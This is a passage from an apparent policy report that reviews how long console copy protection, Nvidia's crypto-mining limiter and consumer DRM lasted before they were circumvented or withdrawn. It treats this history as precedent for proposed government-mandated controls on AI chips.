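Adding these four to Steil's eleven raises the median time to circumvention to six months. The change is clearer among consoles alone, where the median is six months for the seven dated consoles in Steil's list, including handhelds, and two years for the four newer ones. Makers have improved, though four consoles is a small sample.

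fail0verflow showed Linux running on a PlayStation 4 at the 2015 Congress. Dumal (2016), in *PlayStation 4 Cracked by Hacking Group fail0verflow*, noted that the group hadn't released its method, which needed firmware 1.76 when the current version was 3.11. Kotaku nevertheless dates the console's general defeat to 2016. Chen said in 2019 that the PlayStation 4, like the Xbox One, had gone almost six years without a break that allowed piracy or cheating. That is hard to reconcile with Kotaku's date, unless Chen meant only consoles with up-to-date firmware.

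The Switch's protection failed because of a flaw in start-up code permanently written into its Nvidia-made processor. Researchers published the flaw in April 2018, and Nintendo could correct it only in new consoles, so those already sold remained vulnerable. In *The Power of Physical Access*, Trent (2019) used the Switch to argue that copy protection will always fail against people who hold the device, even if they have little or no money. Chen argued the opposite the same year, and the Xbox One's protection held for more than six years after that.

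Nintendo had already tried both kinds of repair on the Wii. It issued nine firmware updates in about three years, and fail0verflow, whose members had broken the console's security, counted only one that added a feature owners would want. The other eight mainly closed holes. But about 30 million of the 73 million Wiis sold left the factory with a flaw in their start-up code that updates never fixed. Fail0verflow's program for launching homebrew had a million users by the end of 2010, a little over 1% of owners. A general defeat lets anyone bypass a restriction, but few Wii owners used this one to run homebrew.

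### Banning modified consoles

A console maker that can't restore the restrictions on a modified console can still bar it from online services. In November 2008, Microsoft warned that it would permanently ban modified Xbox 360s from Xbox Live, its online service. A year later it carried out a large round of bans. Microsoft said these affected "a small percentage" of its more than 20 million members, according to The Register's *Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live* (2009). MCV reported outside estimates of 600,000 to one million bans, which would be 3% to 5% of the membership. Microsoft rejected the higher figure and never gave its own.

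The bans applied to the console as well as the player's account, Kotaku reported at the time, so opening a new account didn't help. They came just as one of the year's most anticipated online games went on sale. EFF saw so many banned consoles for sale on eBay and Craigslist that it thought the total number of bans must be large. The bans therefore also affected people who bought these consoles used and may not have known they were banned.

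Bans discourage owners from breaking the restriction, because they would lose online play, but they don't restore it on a modified machine. A banned Xbox 360 still played copied games offline. Bans also work only as long as the maker can detect modified machines. Microsoft repeated the sweep every November, which suggests that modified consoles kept appearing, and a reader of Steil's blog recalled that the makers of the altered disc drives kept revising them to avoid detection.

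Sony used the same tactic in April 2010, when it made owners choose between Linux and online play. The tactic works well, but only against people who want what the server provides. Microsoft could have reached offline consoles too with the regular online check it planned for the Xbox One, but it dropped the plan in 2013, before the console went on sale.

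## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Console makers control which programs their machines will run. In February 2021 Nvidia tried a narrower restriction on a graphics card, which would run any program but slowed down when it recognised the calculation used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia built this limit into the driver, the firmware and the chip together. It is the closest precedent for software limits on AI chips, because it restricted computing speed rather than copying, and because Nvidia now offers software for locating its AI chips.

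### Why Nvidia slowed its own cards

Until September 2022, the Ethereum network paid miners in new coins for running a repetitive calculation that secured its record of transactions. Graphics cards did this well. Miners rate a card by its hash rate, the number of attempts it makes each second, usually in millions (MH/s). Smith and Cutress (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* that one RTX 3090, then Nvidia's top gaming card, could earn about $15 a day, enough to cover its $1,500 list price in about 100 days. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, which left fewer for gamers during a general chip shortage.

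Nvidia responded on 18 February by announcing that the RTX 3060, a cheaper card due out a week later, would mine Ethereum at about half speed (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Miners could instead buy a new line called CMP, which had no display outputs and used chips that fell short of Nvidia's gaming specifications.

Nvidia had other motives besides helping gamers. CMP cards sold for higher prices, and miners tend to resell their cards. When the previous boom ended in 2018, Nvidia had to compete with the used cards that miners sold off. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, thought the company wanted to avoid a repeat. The SEC, the US securities regulator, later found that mining had been a significant factor in the growth of Nvidia's gaming-card sales in 2017, and that the company had information indicating this at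 the time.

Halving a card's speed doesn't stop anyone from mining on it. It lengthens the time the card takes to pay for itself, which is

*P*/(*sR* − *E*)

days, where *P* is the price of the card, *R* a day's mining revenue at full speed, *s* the share of full speed the card reaches and *E* a day's electricity. If electricity is cheap, halving *s* roughly doubles the wait. An RTX 3060 at full speed made about $5 a day in profit in March 2021, so a buyer who paid the list price of $329 would recover it in about 66 days. At half that profit it would take 132 days, which was still attractive to anyone who expected mining to last another year. *R* also moved with the price of the coin, and Ethereum's price more than doubled between the announcement and its peak that November. A limited card at the peak could therefore earn about as much as an unlimited one had earned in February, if nothing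 else changed.

### What Nvidia said about the limit's strength

Nvidia first told the magazine PC Gamer that the RTX 3060's software "cannot be hacked to remove the limiter". It then narrowed this claim to end users, saying they could not remove the limit from the driver because a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and firmware prevented it, according to Windows Central's *Supposedly unhackable RTX 3060 allegedly hacked to improve crypto mining*.

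The handshake relied on signatures. The card accepted only drivers and firmware that Nvidia had signed, so an owner could not simply edit the limit out. Owners could still choose among Nvidia's signed drivers, but every driver that supported the RTX 3060 at launch contained the limit. The protection therefore also depended on Nvidia never releasing a signed driver for the card without the limit.

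The limit also had to recognise mining without slowing anything else. This was fairly easy with Ethereum, because its calculation uses a card's memory in a way that games and most other computing tasks do not. Smith had not seen the limit trigger in any other use of the RTX 3060. Gamers lost nothing they would notice, which probably explains why the limit angered ordinary customers much less than Denuvo did.

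### Nvidia's own driver, March 2021

Within about two weeks of the launch, several outlets reported that hackers had defeated the limit. Some of these reports were wrong because the miners they described were earning a different coin, to which the limit did not apply, as Tyson (2021) explained in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*.

The limit actually failed on 15 March because of a test driver that Nvidia had released to developers the week before. Two German technology sites confirmed that an RTX 3060 using the driver mined at full speed. Nvidia said the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. By then, other websites had numerous copies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

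The cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, and the driver had no expiry date. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, blamed Nvidia's driver team and told one reader that the company had "made a mistake that they can never undo".

The limit therefore survived 18 days from the day the card went on sale to its first break. General defeat came at the same time, because installing a driver takes no special skill. But the defeat was incomplete, since the driver worked only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of Nvidia's other checks for mining still worked. Small miners therefore gained the most.

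Some of Smith's readers doubted that it was an accident, since Nvidia also profited from cards it sold to miners. None of them offered evidence, and Nvidia later worked hard to restore the limit. The simpler explanation is that Nvidia made the same kind of mistake that had exposed DVDs in 1999 and the game Rage 2 in 2019, when a company trusted with the protected material released something it should have kept back.

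### The revised cards of May 2021

Nvidia could not recall the driver, so it changed the cards. A revised RTX 3060 began shipping in mid-May 2021, and limited versions of the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 followed at the end of the month. The new firmware in all these cards was incompatible with older drivers, including the March one. Nvidia had renewed the limit through new models, so the cards it had already sold kept whatever speed they had.

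Because the bigger cards had first gone on sale without a limit, Nvidia had its partners label the limited versions "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Smith suspected that the law required such a label because Nvidia was adding a restriction to an existing product. Nvidia did not limit the RTX 3090. At $1,500, it earned miners less per dollar spent than the cheaper cards, so it interested them less.

The revised limit held at its intended strength for less than three months. On 15 August 2021, an update to the mining program NBMiner raised Ethereum mining speed on LHR cards from 50% of the full rate to between 68% and 70%, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Liu estimated in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter, Restores 70% Performance on Ampere LHR* that an RTX 3060 Ti could now reach up to 41 MH/s, compared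 with about 30 under the limit and about 60 without it. Other mining programs put the whole card to use again by mining a second cryptocurrency with the remaining 30% at the same time.

Miners then waited almost nine months for full speed. On 7 May 2022 NiceHash, a mining software company, announced that its program restored full Ethereum speed on LHR cards other than the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080 (The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) gives the date). Those two cards had come out in January 2022 with a third version of the limit. On 19 May NiceHash announced that it had recovered 90% of full speed on them too, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022). A reader of Tom's Hardware pointed out that NBMiner had done the same more than a week earlier.

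| Version of the limit | Cards | On sale | Partial defeat | Full speed restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original RTX 3060 | 25 February 2021 | None before the full one | 15 March 2021 (18 days), in some configurations, by Nvidia's own driver |
| 2 | Revised RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080, later also the 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti | Mid to late May 2021 | 15 August 2021 (under 3 months), about 70% of full speed | 7 May 2022 (over 11 months) |
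| 3 | RTX 3050, RTX 3080 12GB | January 2022 | Mid-May 2022 (under 4 months), about 90% of full speed | Not by 19 May 2022 |

The figure of "a year" in several news reports applies only to the full defeat of version 2, and the restriction had already weakened considerably by then. When Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested NiceHash's program on an RTX 3080 Ti, the speed rose from 77 MH/s to between 108 and 110 MH/s. The card had been running at about 70% of its full speed, so the full defeat increased a miner's output by about 40%, whereas removing the original limit would have doubled it.

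When a restriction weakens in steps, the average share of speed it withheld is a more informative measure. Suppose a miner bought a version 2 card on 25 May 2021, always used the best available software, and mined until Ethereum stopped paying miners on 15 September 2022. The limit withheld 50% of the card's speed for 82 days, about 30% for the next 265 days and nothing for the last 131. The average is about 25%, half of what Nvidia had designed. Even this figure overstates the limit's effect, because it leaves out the second currency that some miners earned on the side.

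### Mining-software companies

The people who defeated the limit after March 2021 were mostly commercial developers. Companies that sold add-on chips for consoles had charged for the bypass itself, but mining-software companies compete for miners, who favor the fastest program, so a company that stopped at 70% would lose customers to one that reached 100%. In an announcement that Wccftech reproduced, NiceHash told its users that they could now "earn more profits than any other mining software."

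This competition kept several teams working on the problem for as long as mining was profitable. Miners already ran the companies' programs and updated them regularly for other reasons, so a bypass reached all of them as an ordinary software update, with no change to the card. NiceHash's full bypass did not work for everyone in its first days. The program ran only on Windows at first, and a few owners of the RTX 3060 reported that it made no difference to their cards.

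Competition also gave the developers a reason to keep their methods secret. NiceHash did not explain how its method worked. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* suggested that this was meant to make it harder for Nvidia to respond. SlySoft had been similarly secretive about its Blu-ray key in 2007.

Criminals took advantage of the demand too. Before NiceHash succeeded, someone released a supposed unlocking tool for LHR cards that was in fact malware.

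### The theft by Lapsus$

In early 2022, intruders also used the limit as a bargaining chip. Nvidia learned on 23 February that they had entered its network by using stolen employee credentials and tricking their way past its two-factor login. They took proprietary information, including source code, and leaked some of it online. Nvidia described them in its annual report that March as independent criminals with no link to a government or political cause.

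The intruders were a group called Lapsus$. It threatened to publish a bypass for the mining limit if Nvidia did not meet its terms, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Police then arrested several apparent members, who seem to have been teenagers, and the group never published a bypass. Whether it had a working one is unknown.

NiceHash fully defeated the limit ten weeks after the theft. Despite the timing, no public evidence suggests that the stolen material helped, though this is hard to rule out because NiceHash kept its method secret. Mining companies had been making progress since the previous August without any stolen code.

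Lapsus$ attacked Nvidia itself, where every card's protection originated, and needed neither a laboratory nor inside knowledge of graphics cards. Nvidia had accidentally released a driver in March 2021, and a year later this group of young people with modest resources stole its source code. Both failures came from how Nvidia guarded its own material, not from any weakness in the chip.

### Ethereum stops paying miners

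Ethereum's developers had planned for years to replace mining with proof of stake, a system in which people who lock up coins as a deposit check the transactions. They made the change, known as the Merge, on 15 September 2022, which removed both the reason for Nvidia's limit and the reason to bypass it.

About a month later, Nvidia dropped the limit from its driver without announcing it. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports a test on Ethereum Classic, a much smaller coin that uses nearly the same calculation. An RTX 3080 Ti went from 75 MH/s with the old driver to more than 103 MH/s with the new one. Mining with the card still lost money at that autumn's electricity prices.

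Because Nvidia withdrew the limit, nobody knows how long version 3 would have kept its last 10%, or whether Nvidia would have answered NiceHash with a version 4. Version 3 therefore counts as a censored case. In May, with the Merge only months away, Tom's Hardware had wondered whether a response was still worth the effort.

Nvidia later used such limits again on the RTX 5090D, the version of its top gaming card that it made for China. The card restricted AI work as well as mining, according to a related-story headline in Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

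### Who bought the cards, and at what price

Nvidia promised in May 2021 that the limit would get more cards "at better prices" to gamers. According to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*, more than 80% of its current-generation GeForce cards in the quarter to the end of July had the limit. By January 2022, nearly all its desktop cards did. TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* treated the 80% figure as a sign that most cards had ended up with gamers.

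The figure doesn't show that, because it counts what Nvidia made, and a miner could buy a limited card like anyone else. Every card sells during a shortage, so Nvidia's gaming revenue, which kept growing, would have looked much the same whoever the buyers were. In its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*, Nvidia claimed "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand. The SEC's finding about 2017 is a reason to treat that claim with some caution, though it is easier to know that mining matters than to measure its effect.

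Sales of the CMP cards are a better indicator. If the limit had been steering miners away from gaming cards, they should have bought more CMP cards as unlimited GeForce cards disappeared from the shops. Nvidia expected $400 million of CMP sales for the quarter to the end of July and got $266 million. Sales then fell to $105 million the next quarter and $24 million the quarter after that. This was a 91% drop in six months, during which almost every new gaming card acquired the limit. CMP sales for the whole year were $550 million, against $12.5 billion for gaming.

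Miners may have bought fewer cards of any kind because they expected the Merge. But they also had reason to prefer a limited GeForce card to a CMP card, since they could later sell it to a gamer, whereas hardly anyone would want a used CMP card, which can't drive a screen. Notebookcheck's *Crypto miners reveal Nvidia's LHR solution to get GeForce RTX 30 series* (2022) illustrated its report on miners' attitudes with one miner's collection of two LHR cards and 19 others. The miner may have avoided the limited cards or bought most of the collection before they existed.

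Card prices give the clearest test of the limit's effect, because NiceHash switched it off for most cards at once in May 2022. Seven weeks earlier, Nvidia had warned investors in its annual report that if someone restored the cards' mining speed, miners might buy more of them and leave fewer for gamers. After NiceHash restored it, prices kept falling, as they had since at least the start of the year, and some cards were already selling at or below list price. By then an RTX 3080 Ti mining at full speed earned about $3.50 a day and needed nearly a year to pay for itself, and the Merge, which would end Ethereum mining, was due sooner than that. Mining income affected card prices far more than the limit did.

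The limit probably did divert some cards to gamers in the summer of 2021, when mining was very profitable and the limit still halved mining speed. But TechPowerUp concluded in October 2022 that it had not helped, and attributed the lower prices to the crash in cryptocurrencies and the end of Ethereum mining.

### The data-centre clause of 2017

Nvidia had already tried to control the use of its gaming cards by contract. In December 2017 it changed the licence for its GeForce driver to say that the software was "not licensed for datacenter deployment". The licence restricted only the driver, but a card is of little use without it. Nvidia argued that it had not designed gaming cards to run around the clock in crowded racks, and said it did not mean to stop researchers from using them on a small scale. Critics noted that its data-centre cards cost many times as much for similar work, and that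 the clause protected those prices.

The licence clause expressly allowed only one use of the cards in a data centre, blockchain processing, which includes mining. Just over three years later, Nvidia halved its cards' mining speed.

No technical check enforced the clause. A GeForce card works the same in a data centre as in a home computer, so there was nothing to circumvent and no survival time to measure. Little is known about compliance, because nobody outside Nvidia counts the cards and the company does not seem to have sued any customer over the clause. The large cloud companies built their services on Nvidia's data-centre cards, while smaller firms have openly rented out GeForce cards by the hour.

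That pattern fits what Biddle and colleagues expected of corporations, but it is weak evidence. Large cloud companies wanted the bigger memory, error correction and support that came with the expensive cards, and might have chosen them even without the clause. They also relied on Nvidia for future shipments, so they had more to lose from a dispute with it than a small firm or an anonymous miner did.

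## Restrictions withdrawn after customers objected

Nvidia dropped its mining limit once it no longer had a purpose. Customer objections have led other sellers to drop or loosen restrictions they still wanted. In three well-known cases, the sellers gave in quickly. Sony BMG recalled copy-protected CDs 16 days after a researcher exposed the software on them. Electronic Arts loosened the limit on its game Spore 12 days after release, and Microsoft abandoned a daily online check for the Xbox One 13 days after publishing the details. But customers complained about different things in each case, and some sellers conceded more than others.

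### Sony BMG's hidden software

In early 2005 Sony BMG, the world's second-largest record label, began selling CDs with XCP, copy-protection software from the small British company First4Internet. The discs played normally in a CD player. On a Windows computer, XCP made buyers use its own music player, limited how many copies they could make and kept the songs off their iPods. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Antipiracy Software Opens Door to Electronic Intruders*, it also installed a rootkit, a tool that hides files from a computer's owner and from security software. First4Internet used the rootkit to hide the copy protection, but virus writers could use it to hide their own programs.

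Sony BMG put XCP on 52 albums. By the time of the recall, it had made 4.7 million of the discs and sold 2.1 million, according to an Associated Press report in The Honolulu Advertiser. MediaMax, a separate system from SunnComm, had no rootkit, but it had its own security flaw and installed some of its software even if the buyer rejected the licence terms. Halderman and Felten, in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, count 37 Sony BMG titles and over 20 million discs with MediaMax. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG* (2006) gives 12.6 million discs for both systems together, but that figure covers only January to November 2005, and some MediaMax albums were older.

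*The Magnificence of the Disaster* (Mulligan and Perzanowski, 2007) reports that F-Secure, a Finnish security company, told Sony BMG about the rootkit on 4 October 2005, but a Sony BMG insider told IEEE Spectrum that F-Secure did not raise the security problem until the middle of the month. Customers learned of the rootkit on 31 October, when the security researcher Mark Russinovich described it on his blog. Other researchers had already found problems in Sony BMG's protection, but Mulligan and Perzanowski write that legal risk had discouraged them from publishing. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act may therefore have kept the restriction in place longer by delaying disclosure of its faults.

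Sony BMG at first played the problem down, and its head of digital business asked on public radio why people should care about rootkits when most didn't know what one was. Nine days after Russinovich's post, F-Secure began to see malicious programs that used XCP to hide. Sony BMG suspended production of the discs on 11 November, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sony BMG Pulls CD Anti-Piracy Software* reported. On 15 November Microsoft classed XCP as a security risk and said its anti-virus program would remove it. The next day Sony BMG announced that it would withdraw unsold discs from shops and exchange those it had sold, according to DW's *Sony BMG Recalls Copy-Protected CDs* (2005). The announcement came 43 days after F-Secure's warning and less than eleven months after XCP went on sale.

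The objections reached well beyond people who wanted to copy music. Stewart Baker, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, reminded entertainment companies that "it's your intellectual property, it's not your computer." EFF wrote Sony BMG an open letter, and the band My Morning Jacket sent fans more than a hundred unprotected copies of its album. People were much angrier than they usually are about faulty software. Halderman and Felten think this was partly because a music CD doesn't need software, so buyers saw no reason to accept the risk. They also think customers forgive mistakes more readily than deliberate choices, and someone had deliberately hidden the files and left out a way to remove them. The removal tools Sony BMG later supplied opened new security holes.

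Mulligan and Perzanowski tracked the Amazon music ranking of one XCP album, by the band Van Zant. It fell from 887th two days after Russinovich's post to 1,392nd the next day, after reviewers had warned other shoppers. By late November it was 25,802nd, though the recall had by then made the album hard to buy. Sales in physical shops, where nobody posted warnings, barely changed, so lost sales are an unlikely reason for the recall. Lawsuits, government criticism and the anti-virus companies' decision to remove XCP are more plausible reasons.

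The recall cost about $6.5 million. In May 2006 a federal judge approved a class settlement (EFF, *Customers Will Get Compensation for Flawed Copy-Protection*, 2006). Buyers of XCP discs could get an unprotected replacement and either $7.50 and one album download or three album downloads (Digital Trends, *Sony CD Copy Protection Case Settled*). That December Sony BMG agreed to pay California and Texas $750,000 each (Redmond Channel Partner, *Sony BMG Settles Suit over CD Rootkit Software*, 2006). Texas also required it to destroy the remaining discs and accept five years of outside monitoring (The Austin Chronicle, *Sony CDs Busted by AG*, 2006). Two days after the California settlement, Sony BMG settled with a group of 40 states, agreeing to pay them $4.25 million, refund customers up to $175 for damaged computers and stop using both XCP and MediaMax (New Jersey Attorney General, *Attorney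 General Announces Settlement with SONY/BMG to Resolve Secret Software Case*, 2006). The recall and the payments to states total just over $12 million, not counting refunds, legal fees and the class settlement.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, settled its own charges against Sony BMG in January 2007. The company had to repay up to $150 in repair costs, exchange discs until the end of June, disclose any limits on the packaging, and get buyers' consent before installing anything, according to the FTC's *CDs’ Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks*. The FTC did not forbid copy protection, and New Jersey's attorney general said that music producers were within their rights to protect their music. The regulators objected to the secrecy and the damage, and Sony BMG could have gone on restricting its CDs openly.

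Sony BMG never formally recalled the MediaMax discs, but it stopped making them in December 2005. A year later, no major label was releasing copy-protected CDs. EMI had dropped them because of doubts that they slowed piracy.

### The vendor's incentives and the label's

It is not obvious why Sony BMG risked a valuable reputation by selling such software. Halderman and Felten explain it by the different interests of the label and its vendors. A start-up with few assets and little reputation has less to lose from a security failure than a large company. The vendor also benefits from having its software on as many computers as possible, because installed software can control other labels' discs, which makes the product easier to sell to them. Vendors will therefore take more security risks than the label would like and push harder to get the software installed. A label that fully understood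 the product could insist on its own interests, but Sony BMG probably didn't understand it that well.

Sony BMG should have asked about its vendors' histories. First4Internet's main business had been software that recognises pornographic images, and SunnComm had started out supplying Elvis impersonators. Mulligan and Perzanowski are less inclined than Halderman and Felten to think Sony BMG was poorly informed. One of its parents was an electronics company with plenty of security expertise, and outside reviews of new DRM were common in the music business. They think it more likely that the label knowingly accepted some risk to its customers, though they allow that mistakes contributed. In July 2007 Sony BMG sued SunnComm's successor.

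Like Biddle and colleagues, Halderman and Felten doubted that copy protection could stop file-sharing, and they thought Sony BMG knew this. They believed the label wanted to slow copying between friends and control uses it might later charge for, such as loading songs onto an iPod. They judged CD copy protection mostly ineffective even for these purposes, so Sony BMG gave up little when it withdrew the protection.

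Withdrawal also could not remove every disc from use. People keep CDs for decades, and Halderman and Felten pointed out in 2006 that buyers would still be putting these discs into computers in 2026. They suggested that vendors make the protection switch itself off after a set date. This would cost the label little, because they expected the label to earn nearly all its revenue from a customer's disc within three years.

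### Spore's activation limit

Electronic Arts (EA) released Spore, a game about evolving creatures, on 7 September 2008. It used SecuROM, a copy-protection system whose makers later founded Denuvo. EA had planned to make Spore and another game, Mass Effect, contact its server every ten days, but dropped the plan after complaints, before either game went on sale. The released version of Spore needed one online activation on each computer. Buyers could activate it three times and then had to telephone EA for permission to activate it again, according to Den of Geek's *Has Spore been destroyed by its own DRM?*.

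A piracy group had released a crack four days before Spore came out. The limit applied to people who paid for the game but not to those who downloaded the crack, and many buyers felt that EA had sold them the worse version, as Pinsent Masons' *Woman sues EA over secret Spore DRM* describes. Buyers and would-be buyers protested in Amazon's reviews. When Den of Geek looked, 1,814 of almost 2,000 reviews gave the game one star.

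EA gave way on 19 September, raising the limit to five computers at once and promising to let owners move the game between machines (The Register, 2008). Three days later Melissa Thomas of Maryland filed a proposed class action. Her lawyers objected to SecuROM itself, which they said EA had installed without buyers' explicit knowledge and which owners could not easily remove (Milian, 2008, *Spore SecuROM copy protection system draws lawsuit*). Her law firm had led the case against Sony BMG.

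EA defended the original limit with its finding that 75% of its customers used a game on only one machine and fewer than 1% ever tried more than three. Spore had sold a million copies by late September, so if EA was right, fewer than 10,000 of those buyers would have reached the limit. Most reviewers were therefore objecting to a limit they would probably never reach. Their complaint was about ownership, and one told Den of Geek's readers that EA wanted people to "effectively rent software."

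EA's figures probably understate the inconvenience, because a buyer who rebuilt a computer or wiped its drive could use up an activation without owning a second machine. Activation can also make a game stop working years later, which a survey of current habits would not detect. Tron: Evolution needed SecuROM to start, and it became unplayable in 2019, nearly a decade after its release, when Disney let its SecuROM licence end.

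The three-computer limit had lasted 12 days and the ten-day check had never taken effect, but Spore kept its limit of five activations. The tool for freeing up an activation arrived in December, about three months late. ABC News' *EA Delivers Spore De-Authorization Tool, Keeps Activation Limit* (2008) called this "appeasement by half-measures". EA went further with its next big game, The Sims 3. In March 2009 its studio Maxis said the game would need only a serial code from the box and no online authentication, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Sims 3 won’t have ‘overly invasive’ copy protections* (2009). But EA kept using SecuROM. In 2014 it gave away a collection of Sims 2 games without mentioning that they came with SecuROM, which it did not remove until November 2017.

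Some people thought the protest had also increased piracy. TorrentFreak estimated that people had illegally downloaded Spore 1.7 million times by early December, including more than half a million times in the first ten days, which made it the most pirated PC game of the year (Jenkins, 2008). TorrentFreak blamed the DRM. But Drachen, Bauer and Veitch (2011) compared review scores with file-sharing activity and found that well-reviewed games attract more pirates. Spore was well reviewed and heavily promoted, and a crack was available before launch, so the download count can't show how many people pirated the game out of anger.

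### The Xbox One's daily check

Microsoft (2013) published the rules for its new console, the Xbox One, on 6 June 2013. Owners could play offline for up to 24 hours on their own console, or for one hour on someone else's. After that, no game would run until the console reconnected, although television and film discs would still work. Microsoft also planned to let publishers charge a fee for playing second-hand games.

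In *Microsoft Xbox* (Gaudiosi, 2013), the analyst Michael Pachter explained that Microsoft wanted owners to be able to install a game once and then play it on any Xbox One without the disc. The daily check was meant to stop people from using one disc to put the same game on many consoles.

Players objected that they would lose the right to lend and resell their games, and that the console would stop working without a connection. Retailers also had a stake, as GameStop had sold more than $1 billion of used games the previous year. Sony took advantage at E3, the industry's annual trade show, a few days after Microsoft's post. It drew cheers by saying that its PlayStation 4 would play used games and didn't need a constant connection, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft pulls a 180, says new Xbox One will work offline*. The PlayStation 4 also cost $400, while the Xbox One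 cost $500. Gaudiosi cites reports that the PlayStation 4 was outselling the Xbox One two to one on Amazon after the show.

Don Mattrick, who ran the Xbox business, withdrew the plan on 19 June in another post by Microsoft (2013). Disc games would work offline indefinitely, and owners could lend, sell or rent them as before. The console still had to go online once during setup, and owners could not share or resell downloaded games. The reversal also removed the option of playing a disc game without the disc. According to GameSpot's *Microsoft changing Xbox One policies*, the Xbox One did not go on sale until November, so no customer faced the daily check.

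Analysts interviewed by Gaudiosi disagreed about how much the retreat would help. Billy Pidgeon thought the dispute would have had little effect on launch sales, but that ignoring it could have slowed sales during 2014. Jeremy Miller thought the price gap would keep Sony ahead anyway. The PlayStation 4 did go on to outsell the Xbox One, so the reversal did not undo Microsoft's disadvantage. Dropping the check did not make the console easy to break, because the check was meant to control disc sharing. The protection against unsigned programs worked without it and held for 12 years.

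### Restrictions that sellers kept

These cases are famous partly because the protests worked. Restrictions that customers complained about and then accepted attract less attention. Nobody has counted both kinds, so the success rate of protests is unknown, but some restrictions stayed in place despite complaints much like those about Spore and the Xbox One.

| Restriction | Harm customers named | Could buyers switch to a rival? | Outcome |
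|---|---|---|---|
| Sony BMG's XCP discs, 2005 | Security | Not for the same album | Recalled 16 days after exposure |
| EA's ten-day check, 2008 | Ownership, reliability | Not for the same game | Dropped before launch |
| Spore's limit of three computers, 2008 | Ownership, hidden software | Only to a pirated copy | Raised to five after 12 days |
| Spore's limit of five computers, 2008 | Ownership | Only to a pirated copy | Kept |
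| Xbox One's daily check, 2013 | Ownership, reliability | Yes, to the PlayStation 4 | Dropped after 13 days, before launch |
| Windows activation, from 2001 | Ownership, inconvenience | With difficulty | Kept |
| Removal of Linux from the PlayStation 3, 2010 | Loss of a feature they had paid for | They already owned the console | Kept |

Competition from a rival product explains the Xbox One reversal well, but not why Sony BMG and EA backed down, because no other company sold their albums or their game. Customers could refuse to buy, but Spore sold a million copies during the protest and Van Zant's album kept selling in shops.

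Sony BMG withdrew its copy-protection software mainly because it had provably harmed paying customers. The software had exposed their computers to attack, so a regulator did not have to decide whether a limit on copying was fair. A seller can dispute a complaint that its product is worse than it should be, as Denuvo does when players say it slows their games. Many publishers have kept using Denuvo through twelve years of such complaints.

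Publicity has the most effect around a launch, when reviewers are paying attention and customers have not yet paid. EA and Microsoft each dropped a recurring online check before anyone had bought the product. Sony removed Linux from consoles that people already owned, and 2K added its 14-day checks to games already on sale, so existing customers could no longer respond by refusing to buy. Sellers also had more success with one-time checks. EA kept Spore's activation, and Microsoft kept the Xbox One's online set-up. In 2008, ABC News complained that activation, which it dated to October 2001, had become routine.

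Recurring checks also have practical faults. Halderman and Felten listed several when they explained why neither CD vendor had forced its users to install updates. Any such system locks out computers without an internet connection. A bug could lock out everyone, and if the vendor went bankrupt, nobody could unlock the discs again. They added that heavy-handed measures give users another reason to remove the software, which can leave the restriction weaker than before.

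Whether a seller withdraws a restriction also depends on how much it would lose by doing so. Sony BMG gave up protection that hardly worked, and a crack had made Spore's limit useless against pirates before the game went on sale. The record labels that dropped DRM from downloads between 2007 and 2009 were in a similar position.

Withdrawal can shorten a restriction's life more than attackers do. Suppose attackers defeat a kind of restriction at a steady rate of *b* per year and sellers withdraw it at a steady rate of *w*. If the two are independent, its average life is

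1/(*b* + *w*)

years. A restriction that would last ten years against attackers, but that sellers abandon after two years on average, lasts about 20 months. Making it twice as hard to defeat adds less than two months. The real rates are not independent, because sellers give up a restriction more readily once someone has broken it. For the same reason, a withdrawn restriction was probably weaker than one that its seller kept, and treating it as merely unbroken at the time would make such restrictions look stronger than they were.

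A seller can't withdraw a restriction that a government requires, so customers who object have to persuade the government or buy from someone else. A foreign government that distrusts the product can also press its own companies to buy elsewhere, as China has with US chips that it called a security risk.

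## Proposed software and firmware controls on AI chips

Since early 2024, researchers have published several designs for restrictions that governments could require on AI chips, and Nvidia already runs a milder control of its own. No chipmaker has announced an AI chip that needs a regulator's permission to run.

The designs differ most in what happens when a check fails. A disabling control slows or stops the chip, while a reporting control lets it keep running but sends the owner, the seller or a regulator information about where it is or what it is doing. Discs, games, consoles and mining cards all had disabling controls, so the consumer record is mostly evidence about that kind. Once someone defeats a disabling control, the chip works as if the control had never existed. A reporting control works only if someone notices a missing or doubtful report and acts on it, for example by refusing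 to sell the customer more chips.

| Control | Effect | Layer it rests on | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing by update | Disables | Firmware and protected memory on the chip | Published design |
| Offline licensing built into new chips | Disables | Silicon | Proposal |
| Fixed set of connected chips | Disables links to other chips | Chips or network equipment | Proposal |
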